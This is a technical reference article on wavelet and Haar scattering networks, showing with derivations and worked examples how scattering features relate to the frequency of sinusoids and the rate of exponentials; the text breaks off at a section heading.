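# Reading the features of wavelet scattering networks as signal parameters

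## What a scattering network computes and what it means to read a feature

A wavelet scattering network turns a signal, such as a sound recording, an image or the changing brightness of a star, into a list of numbers that describe it. The network passes the signal through a cascade of filters, takes an absolute value after each filter, and averages the results. It is layered like the convolutional neural networks common in image recognition, but its filters come from a formula rather than being learned from examples. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat set out the theory in *Group Invariant Scattering* (2011), and Andreux, Angles and colleagues presented free software for applying it to signals in one, two and three dimensions in *Kymatio* (2018). More recently, *A useful representation of TESS light curves* (2026) used the method to describe each star observed by the TESS space telescope with,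 typically, a few thousand numbers.

Each number the network outputs is a feature, or scattering coefficient. People often call these features interpretable because the whole calculation can be inspected. Whether a feature also amounts to a known quantity of the signal, such as the frequency of a sinusoid or the growth rate of an exponential, depends on the signal.

### Filters, wavelets and the modulus

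A filter replaces each value of a signal by a weighted sum of the values around it. For a signal $x(t)$ and weights $h$, the output is

$$(x \star h)(t) = \sum_u x(u)\,h(t-u),$$

an operation that mathematicians call convolution. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, the filter is a local average, which smooths the signal and lets only slow changes through. A scattering network contains one such averaging filter, $\phi$. Its width $T$ sets how long a stretch of the signal each feature summarises.

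A wavelet is a filter whose weights oscillate, die away on both sides and add up to zero. It produces no output for a constant signal and a large output for a signal that oscillates at about the wavelet's own frequency. Stretching the wavelet tunes it to slower oscillations. Andén and Mallat (2013), in *Deep Scattering Spectrum*, a paper on audio, write the stretched copies as $\psi_\lambda(t) = \lambda\,\psi(\lambda t)$, where $\lambda$ is the frequency at the centre of the band to which the copy responds. With $Q$ wavelets per octave (a doubling of frequency), each band is about $\lambda/Q$ wide and each wavelet lasts about $2\pi Q/\lambda$, so finer resolution in frequency makes resolution in time coarser. They use $Q = 8$ for the first layer. They usually use the Morlet wavelet, which is a complex oscillation $e^{it}$ multiplied by a bell curve, with a small correction that makes the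 weights add up to zero. Its real and imaginary parts oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart.

The modulus is the absolute value of a number, which for a complex number $a + ib$ means $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. When a pure tone $A\cos(\omega t)$ passes through a Morlet wavelet, the output is very nearly $\tfrac{A}{2}\,\hat\psi(\omega/\lambda)\,e^{i\omega t}$, where $\hat\psi$ is the strength of the unstretched wavelet's response at each frequency. This complex number circles zero $\omega/2\pi$ times per unit of time, but its modulus, $\tfrac{A}{2}|\hat\psi(\omega/\lambda)|$, is constant. If the tone swells and fades, the modulus follows the outline of the oscillation, called its envelope, and drops the individual swings.

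Without the modulus, the final average would be useless. Bruna and Mallat (2012) explain in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* that a wavelet filter's output averages to zero over all time, whatever the signal, because the filter's weights add up to zero. Another linear step that treats every position alike would leave the average at zero, so the step has to be nonlinear. They also require it to preserve the size of the signal, not to enlarge the difference between two signals, and to give the same result whether one warps the signal before or after it. Together with a mild smoothness condition, these requirements leave only the modulus, up to a constant phase factor.

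### From order 0 to order 2

The simplest feature is a plain local average of the signal:

$$S_0x(t) = x\star\phi(t).$$

It loses everything fast. To get some of that back, the network filters the signal with each wavelet $\psi_{\lambda_1}$, takes the modulus, and only then averages:

$$S_1x(t,\lambda_1) = |x\star\psi_{\lambda_1}|\star\phi(t).$$

This feature measures how strongly, on average, the signal oscillates near the frequency $\lambda_1$ around the time $t$. Again the average discards something. A steady hum and a string of short beeps can have the same mean strength in a band. The network therefore returns to the envelope $|x\star\psi_{\lambda_1}|$ as it was before averaging, treats it as a new signal, and repeats the procedure with a second wavelet:

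$$S_2x(t,\lambda_1,\lambda_2) = \big||x\star\psi_{\lambda_1}|\star\psi_{\lambda_2}\big|\star\phi(t).$$

The result measures how strongly the envelope in the band $\lambda_1$ fluctuates at the rate $\lambda_2$. The same step can be repeated with a third wavelet and further ones. Each repetition must start from the unaveraged envelope, because averaging removes the fluctuations that the next wavelet would detect.

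Mallat calls the list of wavelets $p = (\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m)$ a path. If $U[\lambda]x = |x\star\psi_\lambda|$ stands for one wavelet-and-modulus step, the feature that belongs to the path is

$$S[p]x = U[\lambda_m]\cdots U[\lambda_2]\,U[\lambda_1]x\star\phi,$$

and its order is $m$, the number of steps. The empty path gives $S_0$. The sequence matters, since the same two wavelets in reverse give a different feature. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026), a study of texture images, still uses this definition, and like most implementations it keeps only the paths on which every wavelet is tuned to slower changes than the one before. Little is lost by that, because an envelope varies more slowly than the oscillation it encloses. By the estimates of Andén and Mallat, a window of 1,024 samples with eight wavelets per octave in the first layer and one in the second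 yields about 80 features of order 1 and 400 of order 2.

How much each order matters depends on the length of the window. In speech recordings, Andén and Mallat found 94.5 percent of the signal's energy in order 1 and 4.8 percent in order 2 when the window lasted 23 milliseconds. At 370 milliseconds, the shares were 34.9 and 53.3 percent, with another 11.6 percent in order 3. Anyone reading the features of a long window therefore has to interpret order 2, whose formula is harder to understand at a glance.

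The average also makes the features insensitive to shifts. Delaying a recording by a time $c$ delays every filtered signal and every envelope by $c$ and leaves them otherwise unchanged. An average over a window much longer than $c$ barely changes. With a flat window of 1,000 samples, for example, a delay of 10 samples replaces ten of the values in the sum and keeps the other 990. Mallat bounds the change in the average by a constant times $|c|$ divided by the width of the window, and proves that for suitable wavelets the distance between the features of a signal and those of its shifted copy goes to zero as the window grows. For the same reason, a feature does not show where in the window something happened.

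### The Haar scattering network

Chen, Cheng and Mallat (2014), in *Unsupervised Deep Haar Scattering on Graphs*, introduced a version that needs nothing but addition, subtraction and absolute values. It rests on the Haar wavelet, the simplest of all, whose weights are a block of $+1$s followed by an equal block of $-1$s. Each layer of the network takes numbers two at a time and applies the pair operation

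$$(a,b)\;\longrightarrow\;(a+b,\;|a-b|).$$

The sum $a+b$ corresponds to the averaging filter, and the absolute difference $|a-b|$ corresponds to a wavelet followed by a modulus. Together they determine the two numbers but not which came first. The larger number is half of $a+b+|a-b|$, and the smaller is half of $a+b-|a-b|$.

The rule that says which numbers go together is the pairing. Let $F_j(n,q)$ be the output of layer $j$, where $n$ numbers the groups of signal values and $q$ the types of feature. Layer 0 is the signal itself, $F_0(n,0)=x(n)$. If the pairing joins two groups whose features of type $q$ are $u$ and $v$, the next layer holds, for the joined group $n$,

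$$F_{j+1}(n,2q)=u+v,\qquad F_{j+1}(n,2q+1)=|u-v|.$$

Take the signal 7, 3, 4, 2 and pair neighbours. In the first layer, 7 and 3 give the sum 10 and the difference 4, while 4 and 2 give the sum 6 and the difference 2. The second layer combines the two sums with each other and the two differences with each other:

| $q$ | Path | Formula for the signal $a, b, c, d$ | Value | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
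| 0 | sum, sum | $a+b+c+d$ | 16 | 0 |
| 1 | sum, difference | $\lvert (a+b)-(c+d)\rvert$ | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | difference, sum | $\lvert a-b\rvert+\lvert c-d\rvert$ | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | difference, difference | $\big\lvert\lvert a-b\rvert-\lvert c-d\rvert\big\rvert$ | 2 | 2 |

The order of a Haar feature is the number of differences on its path. The binary digits of $q$ give this path, with 0 for a sum and 1 for a difference. The two features of order 1 measure variation at two scales, between neighbours ($q=2$) and between halves of the signal ($q=1$). After $J$ layers, each feature depends on $2^J$ signal values.

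The meaning of each output number depends on how the values are paired. Pairing the first value with the third and the second with the fourth gives 16, 6, 4, 2 for the same signal, instead of 16, 4, 6, 2. Haar features also lack the smooth insensitivity to shifts that a sliding window provides. Rotating the signal by one place, to 3, 4, 2, 7, changes the output to 16, 2, 6, 4, although rotating it by two places leaves the output unchanged. Cheng, Chen and Mallat (2016), in *Deep Haar scattering networks*, choose the pairing from unlabelled training data by matching numbers that tend to be close in value. The pairing in a Haar network can therefore be learned, even though the arithmetic is fixed.

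Cheng and colleagues assume that the input is positive, so taking the absolute value of the sum would make no difference. For other data they refer to the 2014 version, which leaves the sum as it is. The sign of the sum is needed to recover pairs with negative values correctly. For example, 3 and $-5$ have a sum of $-2$ and an absolute difference of 8, from which the two formulas above return 3 and $-5$. If the sum were replaced by its absolute value, 2, the formulas would return 5 and $-3$. Because the sum keeps its sign, a feature of order 0 can be negative, while all the others are zero or more.

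### The claim, and four senses of "interpretable"

Fernandes Neto (2018), in *Building Function Approximators on top of Haar Scattering Networks*, offered the Haar network as a more transparent alternative to ordinary neural networks, which had a reputation as black boxes. He allowed negative inputs, and his pair operation does not take the absolute value of the sum. A matrix form later in the paper takes the absolute value of every output, which gives a different network for a sinusoid because its values can be negative. From simulated signals and well-fitting regressions on their features, he concluded that "the extracted features actually have an understandable mathematical interpretation". He wrote that the features seem to represent details for each value of the parameter, for both sinusoids and exponentials. His discussion gives no formula relating any one feature to a frequency or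 a rate.

Saito and Weber (2025), who use scattering features to classify signals, are much more cautious. *Explainable and Class-Revealing Signal Feature Extraction* observes that one can find out which features a classifier relies on and still not know what they mean. They write that only the path, meaning which wavelets the signal went through, is explicitly available. What the feature stands for in the original signal "has been elusive", mainly because of the modulus. Bruna and Mallat had made a similar remark about convolutional networks in general, where the nonlinearity makes it hard to relate coefficient values to properties of the signal.

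The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of signals. Fernandes Neto studied signals that follow a formula with a parameter, so there was a definite quantity for the features to reveal. Saito and Weber studied classes of signals, such as sonar echoes, for which nobody has such a formula. *Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions* (2026), on image analysis, falls somewhere between the two. It reads each coefficient as the energy at one scale, orientation and location, and applies this reading only to the fixed filters, not to the trained part of its system. That reading suits a feature with one wavelet on its path, if "energy" loosely means strength (the standard feature averages the modulus, not its square). It does not explain what a feature of order 2 measures.

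Much of the disagreement goes away once one separates four things that "interpretable" can mean here:

- The computation is known. Given the path and the formula for the wavelet, or the pairing in a Haar network, anyone can recompute the feature.
- The feature has a closed form. For a signal family, meaning all the signals that share one formula with free parameters, an explicit expression gives the feature in terms of those parameters.
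- The parameter is recoverable. Different parameter values give different features, so that one can work back from the features to the parameter. A recovery test checks this, usually with a regression, and reports R², the share of the parameter's variance that the regression explains.
- The feature corresponds to a pattern. Someone can draw the shape in the original signal to which the feature responds.

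A small calculation, made for this reference from the pair operation and not taken from a published paper, shows how these come apart. Let the signal be a ramp of four values, $c,\ c+s,\ c+2s,\ c+3s$, with starting value $c$ and slope $s$. Two Haar layers with neighbours paired give

$$4c+6s,\qquad 4|s|,\qquad 2|s|,\qquad 0.$$

All four features have a closed form. Either feature of order 1 gives the steepness of the ramp, while the feature of order 2 is zero for every ramp, so it carries no information about the slope. The direction of the slope cannot be recovered, because the rising ramp 0, 1, 2, 3 and the falling ramp 3, 2, 1, 0 both give 6, 4, 2, 0. With the same network and features, a recovery test would therefore give an R² of 1 on rising ramps alone, but 0 if it included each ramp together with its mirror image. The feature $2|s|$ responds to steps between paired neighbours in either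 direction, so it does not specifically detect ramps. For example, its value is 2 for both the signal 1, 2, 2, 1 and the ramp 1, 2, 3, 4.

Knowing the computation is the weakest of the four senses. Every scattering feature meets it by construction, and in a sense so do the features of a trained network once someone publishes the weights, although no formula gives those weights. Recovery is stronger but doesn't require understanding, since a regression may extract a frequency from features that nobody can explain. A closed form explains the feature, but only within its signal family, and a photograph or a sonar recording may not belong to any family that anyone can write down. For such signals, searching for a pattern is often the only way to learn more about a feature than its path. These four senses are the standard for the cases that follow, starting with the one that looks easiest, a single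 sinusoid in a Haar network.

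## The frequency of a sinusoid in a Haar network

A sinusoid $x(t)=A\sin(\omega t+p)$ has three parameters. The amplitude $A$ is the height of its peaks, the phase $p$ sets where in the cycle the wave starts, and the frequency $\omega$ is the angle, in radians, by which the wave advances from one sample to the next. A wave that repeats every $P$ samples has $\omega=2\pi/P$. We only need to consider frequencies between 0 and $\pi$, because a faster wave sampled at whole-number times has the same values as some wave in that range.

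The first layer of a Haar network measures the frequency of a sinusoid if one reads the sums and differences together. Deeper layers also have formulas for a sinusoid, but most of them no longer single out one frequency.

### The difference-to-sum ratio

The derivation below was worked out for this reference from the definition of the pair operation. Suppose the pairing joins samples that lie $s$ steps apart, so that $s=1$ means neighbours. The school formulas for adding and subtracting two sines give

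$$x(t)+x(t+s)=2A\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega s}{2}\right)\sin\!\left(\omega t+p+\tfrac{\omega s}{2}\right),$$

$$x(t+s)-x(t)=2A\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\omega s}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\omega t+p+\tfrac{\omega s}{2}\right).$$

Before the absolute value, the sum and the difference are both sinusoids of frequency $\omega$, a quarter of a cycle apart, and their amplitudes depend on $\omega$. A slow wave hardly changes between neighbouring samples, so the sum is almost twice the signal and the difference is close to zero. A wave with $\omega=\pi$ changes sign at every sample, so the sum is zero and the difference is as large as it can be.

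The half of this result about sums is standard in signal processing. Smith (2007), in *Amplitude Response*, derives the same factor, $2|\cos(\omega/2)|$ in the units used here, for a filter that adds each sample to the previous one. Course notes from CCRMA, Stanford University's computer music centre, extend it to samples any number of steps apart.

The absolute value of a sinusoid, averaged evenly over its cycle, is $2/\pi$ of the peak, or about 0.637. The mean sizes of the sums and of the differences are therefore

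$$M_+=\frac{4A}{\pi}\left|\cos\frac{\omega s}{2}\right|,\qquad M_-=\frac{4A}{\pi}\left|\sin\frac{\omega s}{2}\right|.$$

Neither number alone is a frequency, because each also depends on the amplitude. A wave with amplitude 1 and period 8 has the same $M_-$ as one with amplitude 1.96 and period 16. Dividing one mean by the other removes the amplitude:

$$R=\frac{M_-}{M_+}=\left|\tan\frac{\omega s}{2}\right|.$$

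For neighbouring samples, the difference-to-sum ratio is $R=\tan(\omega/2)$. It increases from 0 at $\omega=0$ without limit as $\omega$ approaches $\pi$, so each value of $R$ corresponds to exactly one frequency, $\omega=2\arctan R$. In the terms set out earlier, the ratio has a closed form and the frequency is recoverable from it.

Since the squares of a sine and a cosine add up to 1, the amplitude can also be recovered as $A=\tfrac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{M_+^2+M_-^2}$. This is a special case of a theorem by Chen and colleagues that each Haar layer exactly doubles the sum of the squares of its inputs, for any signal. For a sinusoid, the frequency determines only how the layer divides that total between sums and differences.

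### A wave with period 8

Take $x(t)=\sin(\pi t/4)$ at the times 0 to 7, which cover one full period, and pair neighbours:

| Times | Values | Sum | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 0.707 | 1.707 | 0.293 |
| 4 and 5 | 0, −0.707 | −0.707 | 0.707 |
| 6 and 7 | −1, −0.707 | −1.707 | 0.293 |

The mean absolute difference is 0.5 and the mean absolute sum is 1.207. Their ratio is 0.414, which is the tangent of 22.5 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 45 degrees per sample, or a period of 8 samples. The amplitude formula gives 1.026 instead of 1 because four pairs are too few for the mean absolute value to be exactly $2/\pi$ of the peak.

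The ratio is exact for this wave because the wave advances by a quarter of a cycle from one pair to the next, so the magnitudes of the sine and cosine swap. Both averages are then off by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. In general, the match is only approximate for a short record. The first six samples of the same wave, for example, give a ratio of 0.547 and a period of about 6.3.

A longer record usually helps because the pairs fall on many different points of the cycle. It does not help if the period is a small whole number that makes the pairs return to the same few points. For a wave with period 6, the correct ratio is 0.577, but the ratio from neighbouring pairs can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.667, depending on the phase, no matter how many full periods one records. For period 10, the largest error is about 5 percent.

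The answer for period 6 would be exact if we averaged squares instead of absolute values and took the square root of the ratio at the end. Scattering networks avoid squares because, as *A new approach to observational cosmology using the scattering transform* (2020) explains, statistics that multiply several signal values together are unstable when the data contain outliers.

The four signed sums in the table add up to zero, as they do for any sinusoid over full periods when the pairs are spread evenly over the cycle. A Haar network that keeps the signs of its sums and adds them up in later layers therefore produces an order-0 feature of zero. To obtain the ratio, one has to average the absolute values of the first layer's sums separately. The mean absolute difference needs no extra step, because the path that starts with a difference and continues with sums already contains it. For the eight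 samples above, that path ends in 2, which is four times the mean absolute difference of 0.5.

### What the second layer does to the sums

The second layer combines the outputs of neighbouring pairs. The sums from the first layer form a sinusoid, and those of neighbouring pairs lie two samples apart, so the derivation above applies again with $s=2$. The difference-to-sum ratio becomes $|\tan\omega|$. Continuing along sums, layer $j$ compares groups whose starting points lie $2^{j-1}$ samples apart, and its ratio is

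$$R_j=\left|\tan\!\left(2^{\,j-2}\omega\right)\right|.$$

From the second layer on, more than one frequency can give the same ratio. Periods of 8 and 2.67 samples both give $R_2=1$. Four frequencies share almost every value of $R_3$, and eight share almost every value of $R_4$. For example, a fourth-layer ratio of 1 could come from a period of 32, 10.7, 6.4 or 4.6 samples, or from any of four shorter ones. This happens because the gap between the two groups is larger than in the first layer. A wave that advances by 30 degrees between the groups has the same ratio between the sizes of its sums and differences as one that advances by 330 degrees.

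The first-layer ratio shows which of these frequencies is correct, since it is 0.414 for period 8 and 2.414 for period 2.67. Deeper ratios can work better for a wave known to be slow. With a period of 1,000 samples, neighbouring values barely differ and $R_1$ is only 0.003, so a little noise would hide it. The eighth-layer ratio is 0.43, and it identifies the frequency uniquely as long as the period is longer than 256 samples. Deeper layers lose some frequencies entirely. Any four consecutive samples of a wave with period 4 add up to zero, so the ratio along the path of sums is undefined (0/0) from the third layer on.

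The small example also shows how quickly the averages become unreliable. Eight samples yield two groups in the second layer, with sums of 2.414 and −2.414 and differences of 1 and 1. Their ratio is 0.414, although the formula gives 1. Recording more periods would not change the ratio, because each group of four samples covers exactly half a cycle, so the groups always start at the same two points in the cycle. Starting the grouping at times 0, 1, 2 and 3 and averaging over all four gives a ratio of exactly 1.

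Those four starting points give four different pairings. Chen and colleagues prove a related result for general signals: one pairing loses information, but the features of $2^J$ suitably chosen pairings, where $J$ is the number of layers, are enough to reconstruct almost every signal.

### What the second layer does to the differences

The second layer receives the absolute values of the differences. For a sinusoid, these form a rectified wave, $2A|\sin(\omega/2)|\cdot|\cos(\cdot)|$, which is a row of identical humps with a sharp corner at each zero. It repeats twice as often as the original sinusoid because the negative humps have become positive.

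It is also no longer a sinusoid. Kiel University's *Example*, a page of lecture notes on the absolute value of a sine, works out its components:

$$|\sin u|=\frac{2}{\pi}-\frac{4}{\pi}\left(\frac{\cos 2u}{3}+\frac{\cos 4u}{15}+\frac{\cos 6u}{35}+\cdots\right).$$

The constant term is the average, 0.637. The other terms are the even harmonics, which are waves at even multiples (two, four, six and so on) of the original frequency. The original frequency is missing. The harmonics shrink quickly, from two thirds the size of the constant term for the strongest to two fifteenths for the next.

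The network then keeps one difference per pair of samples, which is too few to follow fast harmonics. A wave with a period of 5.33 samples has a period of 2.67 samples after rectification, but the differences that the network keeps repeat only every 8 samples. A frequency estimated from these differences would be lower than that of the original wave.

Adding two neighbouring first-layer differences in the second layer doubles their mean on average and gives no new information. Subtracting them gives the feature of order 2, whose average also has a closed form, again derived for this reference. Write $g(u)=|\cos u|$. Two neighbouring differences lie two samples apart, so the quantity to average over the cycle is $|g(u)-g(u+2\omega)|$. For $\omega$ up to $\pi/2$, the first term is larger between $u=-\omega$ and $u=\pi/2-\omega$, where the area between the two curves is $2(\sin\omega+\cos\omega-1)$.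 The other half of the hump contributes the same area. Dividing the total by the hump's length, $\pi$, gives an average of $\tfrac{4}{\pi}(\sin\omega+\cos\omega-1)$. With absolute values around the sine and the cosine, the formula holds for every frequency.

The four features of a two-layer network then have these mean sizes, taken over all starting phases and divided by their common factor $8A/\pi$:

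| $q$ | Path | Mean size divided by $8A/\pi$ | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | sum, sum | $\lvert\cos(\omega/2)\cos\omega\rvert$ | 0 |
| 1 | sum, difference | $\lvert\cos(\omega/2)\sin\omega\rvert$ | 1 |
| 2 | difference, sum | $\lvert\sin(\omega/2)\rvert$ | 1 |
| 3 | difference, difference | $\lvert\sin(\omega/2)\rvert\,\big(\lvert\sin\omega\rvert+\lvert\cos\omega\rvert-1\big)$ | 2 |

In the branch that began with a difference, the difference-to-sum ratio is thus $|\sin\omega|+|\cos\omega|-1$. It is zero for a very slow wave, rises to 0.414 at period 8, falls back to zero at period 4, and then goes through the same values again. Almost every value corresponds to four frequencies; for example, periods of 16, 5.33, 3.2 and 2.29 samples all give 0.307. The feature is a known function of the frequency, but calling it "a frequency" would be wrong. It measures how unevenly the pairs sample the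 humps, which exist only because the first layer removed the signs.

Chen and colleagues describe an order-2 feature of any signal as an average of how much the signal's increments at one scale vary at another. This description also holds for a pure sinusoid, but the sinusoid's increments have a constant amplitude and differ from one to the next in their position in the cycle.

The phase matters just as much in this branch. For the eight samples above, the ratio happens to match the formula's value of 0.414. Sampling the same wave half a step later makes all the first-layer differences equal, and the ratio drops to 0. Sampling it half a step earlier makes every other first-layer difference zero, and the ratio is 1. Each further difference along a path takes another absolute value of a wave that already has corners, so the formulas split into more and more cases.

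Taking the absolute value of the sums as well, as in one of the formulas in Fernandes Neto, does not avoid the problem. It gives the mean size of the sums directly, but it also rectifies them. The second layer's ratio is then $|\sin\omega|+|\cos\omega|-1$ in both branches, so neither gives the simpler reading $|\tan\omega|$.

### The sign of the frequency

The frequency parameter in Fernandes Neto's sinusoid regression runs through zero, so it can be negative. For a wave that starts at phase zero, $\sin(-\omega t)=-\sin(\omega t)$, so reversing the sign of the frequency inverts the wave. Every sum and difference keeps its magnitude, so all the ratios above are the same for $\omega$ and $-\omega$. The signed sums do change sign, but their average is zero over full periods, so it differs between the two frequencies only if the record ends partway through a period. If the phase is unknown, even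 this difference can't determine the sign of the frequency, because an inverted sinusoid is the same as an ordinary one that starts half a cycle later.

### Precise readings from imprecise filters

Balestriero and Glotin (2017), in *Linear Time Complexity Deep Fourier Scattering Network and Extension to Nonlinear Invariants*, consider Haar scattering unsuitable for general tasks, partly because of its "poor frequency resolution of one wavelet per octave". According to the formulas above, the first-layer difference responds most strongly at $\omega=\pi$. It still has 71 percent of its maximum response one octave lower and 38 percent two octaves lower. The Haar wavelet that subtracts four samples from the next four responds most strongly to a period of about 10.7 samples, but has a second peak, 37 percent as high, at a period of about 2.7 samples.

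The ratio can recover the frequency exactly even though both filters are broad, because the signal contains only one sinusoid. Two colour-sensitive cells with overlapping ranges can likewise identify the wavelength of a single pure light. Resolution matters once the signal contains something else, because a broad filter lets that through too.

A constant offset makes the frequency estimate wrong. Adding 1 to every value of the period-8 wave leaves the mean absolute difference at 0.5 but raises the mean absolute sum from 1.207 to 2. The ratio falls to 0.25, which corresponds to a period of 12.8 samples. This particularly affects the Haar network of Cheng and colleagues, which assumes positive inputs, because a sinusoid is positive only with an added offset. Subtracting the mean of the record before the first layer corrects the error, but there is no such simple fix for a signal with two tones.

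### The same tone in a narrow complex wavelet

With a Morlet wavelet, the modulus of a pure tone is constant. *Classification with Invariant Scattering Representations* (Bruna and Mallat, 2011) gives the general case of several cosines, where the modulus is a constant plus terms that depend on the differences between the frequencies.

The Haar wavelet behaves differently because it is real. A real sinusoid is the sum of two complex numbers that circle zero in opposite directions, one at frequency $\omega$ and the other at $-\omega$. A complex wavelet passes mainly one of them, but a real filter passes both equally, so they cancel to zero twice per period and produce the corners of the rectified wave. Bruna and Mallat point out that such zeros create high frequencies in the modulus, and that complex wavelets are important for reducing the number of zeros. Andén and Mallat note that the Morlet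 wavelet's response to negative frequencies is small but not strictly zero, so a faint ripple at twice the tone's frequency remains.

A wavelet applied to a constant gives zero, so the constant modulus of a pure tone in a Morlet network produces no order-2 features, apart from the effect of that faint ripple. A sizeable order-2 feature there indicates that the strength in the band fluctuates. In a Haar network, however, even a tone of constant strength can produce an order-2 feature as large as 41 percent of the order-1 feature in the same branch.

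Complex wavelets also make the result less dependent on where the samples fall. Selesnick, Baraniuk and Kingsbury (2005), in *The Dual-Tree Complex Wavelet Transform*, moved a single spike by four samples and compared the energy of the wavelet coefficients at one scale. The energy rose from 0.046 to 0.085 with a real wavelet (longer and smoother than Haar's) but stayed at 0.124 with a complex one.

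A constant modulus is still not a frequency. Like the mean Haar difference, it depends on both the amplitude and the frequency of the tone, and Bruna and Mallat observe that it loses the exact position of a frequency within its octave. Comparing two neighbouring wavelets restores it. If their responses are bell curves of equal width $\sigma$ around the frequencies $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two constants, a short calculation made for this reference gives

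$$\ln\frac{r_2}{r_1}=\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{\sigma^2}\left(\omega-\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{2}\right).$$

The amplitude cancels, as it does in the Haar ratio, and the result varies linearly with $\omega$, so each frequency gives a different value.

With eight wavelets per octave, neighbouring bands are 9 percent apart in frequency, compared with a factor of two in a Haar network. A tone an octave below the centre of a band is about four bandwidths away and produces almost no response in that band. These narrower bands require longer wavelets. By Andén and Mallat's estimate, a wavelet tuned to a period of 8 samples extends over about 64 samples, while the first Haar layer works with two at a time.

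## The rate of an exponential and the memory of an autoregressive process

An exponential $x(t)=Ae^{bt}$ changes by the same factor, $e^b$, at every step. Compound interest and radioactive decay both follow this form. The amplitude $A$ is the value at time 0, and the rate $b$ is positive for growth and negative for decay. The signal doubles at each step when $b=\ln 2\approx 0.693$ and halves when $b=-\ln 2$.

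The Haar network handles exponentials more easily than sinusoids because a single pair of samples gives the exact ratio for an exponential, while the ratio for a sinusoid settles only after averaging over the cycle. An autoregressive process, in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus new noise, is closely related to the exponential, but the same ratio means something different for it. Except where the text names a source, the derivations and worked examples in this section are original to this reference.

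### One ratio for every pair

For two samples that lie $s$ steps apart, the pair operation gives

$$x(t)+x(t+s)=(1+e^{bs})\,Ae^{bt},\qquad |x(t+s)-x(t)|=|e^{bs}-1|\,|A|\,e^{bt}.$$

Both outputs are the original exponential multiplied by a constant. The absolute value preserves this form because an exponential never crosses zero. The next layer therefore also receives exponentials, so every Haar feature, at any depth and on any path, is a scaled copy of the original exponential.

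Dividing the difference by the sum removes both the amplitude and the time:

$$R=\frac{|e^{bs}-1|}{e^{bs}+1}=\tanh\frac{|b|s}{2}.$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, starts at 0, rises steadily and levels off at 1. With neighbours paired, the ratio in layer $j$ is $\tanh(2^{j-2}|b|)$, which gives $\tanh(|b|/2)$ in the first layer and $\tanh|b|$ in the second. The formula is the same as for a sinusoid along the path of sums, except that tanh replaces tan.

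The signal 1, 2, 4, 8 has $b=\ln 2$. The first layer gives the sums 3 and 12 and the differences 1 and 4, so the ratio is 1/3 in both pairs. The second layer gives the following features, where $g=e^b$ is the growth factor per step:

| Path | Formula for $A=1$ | Value for 1, 2, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| sum, sum | $(1+g)(1+g^2)$ | 15 |
| sum, difference | $(1+g)\,\lvert g^2-1\rvert$ | 9 |
| difference, sum | $\lvert g-1\rvert\,(1+g^2)$ | 5 |
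| difference, difference | $\lvert g-1\rvert\,\lvert g^2-1\rvert$ | 3 |

The second-layer ratio is 0.6 both in the branch that began with a sum (9/15) and in the branch that began with a difference (3/5). The growth factor is $(1+R)/(1-R)$, where $R$ is the first-layer ratio, so $R=1/3$ gives a growth factor of 2.

For a pure exponential, the order-2 feature adds no information because the other three features determine it. Here $15\times 3=9\times 5$, and the same relation holds for every $g$. The order-2 feature can still show that a signal is not an exponential. The ramp 1, 2, 3, 4 has the features 10, 4, 2 and 0, which break the relation because $10\times 0\neq 4\times 2$.

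Every value of the ratio corresponds to exactly one $|b|$, in deep layers as well as in the first. But deep layers distinguish fast exponentials poorly, because tanh levels off. For a signal that doubles at every step, the fifth-layer ratio is 0.99997, and a tiny measurement error would hide the difference between this signal and one that triples. Deep layers work better for slow exponentials. If doubling takes 1,000 samples, the first-layer ratio is only 0.0003, while the tenth-layer ratio is 0.18.

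### Growth or decay

The ratio depends on $|b|$, so it cannot distinguish growth from decay. Reversing the example to 8, 4, 2, 1 gives the sums 12 and 3, the differences 4 and 1, and the ratio 1/3 again. The second layer gives the same four features, 15, 9, 5 and 3, because the pair operation ignores the order of its inputs and reversing this signal only swaps them.

The first-layer sums still show the sign of the rate $b$ in their trend across positions. They go from 3 to 12 in the growing signal and from 12 to 3 in the decaying one. Each position covers two samples, so the factor from one sum to the next is $e^{2b}$. The rate $b$ is therefore half the logarithm of that factor, which is 0.693 for the growing signal and −0.693 for the decaying one.

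The trend thus gives both the rate and its sign without the ratio. Averaging over all positions removes the trend, as does using a network deep enough for each feature to cover the whole record. Finding the sign requires at least two positions, obtained either by stopping a layer early or by comparing successive windows.

### An added constant

Many real decays end at a nonzero level. A cup of coffee cools to room temperature, and a detector's reading falls to its background level. The signal is then $C+Ae^{bt}$. The constant $C$ cancels in every difference but enters every sum twice.

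Adding 1 to each value in the example gives 2, 3, 5, 9. The differences are still 1 and 4, but the sums are now 5 and 14. The mean difference divided by the mean sum is 0.263, which corresponds to a growth factor of 1.71 instead of 2. The two pairs now have different ratios, 0.2 and 0.286, which is a warning sign because a pure exponential has the same ratio everywhere.

Subtracting the mean of the record fixes this problem for a sinusoid over full periods, but makes it worse here. The mean of 1, 2, 4, 8 is 3.75, which is part of the exponential rather than a background level. After the subtraction, the ratio of the mean sizes is 0.556, which would imply a growth factor of 3.5.

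Adding a constant to the signal does not change the growth from one difference to the next, which is still 4/1, or $e^{2b}$. For the same reason, the second-layer ratio stays at 3/5 in the branch that began with a difference, while in the branch that began with a sum it falls from 3/5 to 9/19, or about 0.47. The order-2 feature is redundant for a pure exponential but useful when the baseline is unknown, because dividing it by the feature on the path (difference, sum) gives $\tanh|b|$.

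Chemists have long used the same cancellation. In a first-order reaction, the measured quantity exponentially approaches a final value that is often unknown. Guggenheim's method subtracts readings taken a fixed interval apart, which cancels the final value. Moore (1972), in *Analysis of kinetic data for a first-order reaction*, instead fitted the whole curve by least squares, and counted it as an advantage that the readings no longer had to be evenly spaced. A Haar network does need evenly spaced readings. Like any method based on differences, it also has trouble with a slow exponential, which changes so little between neighbouring readings that noise can easily hide the change.

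### Two exponentials at once

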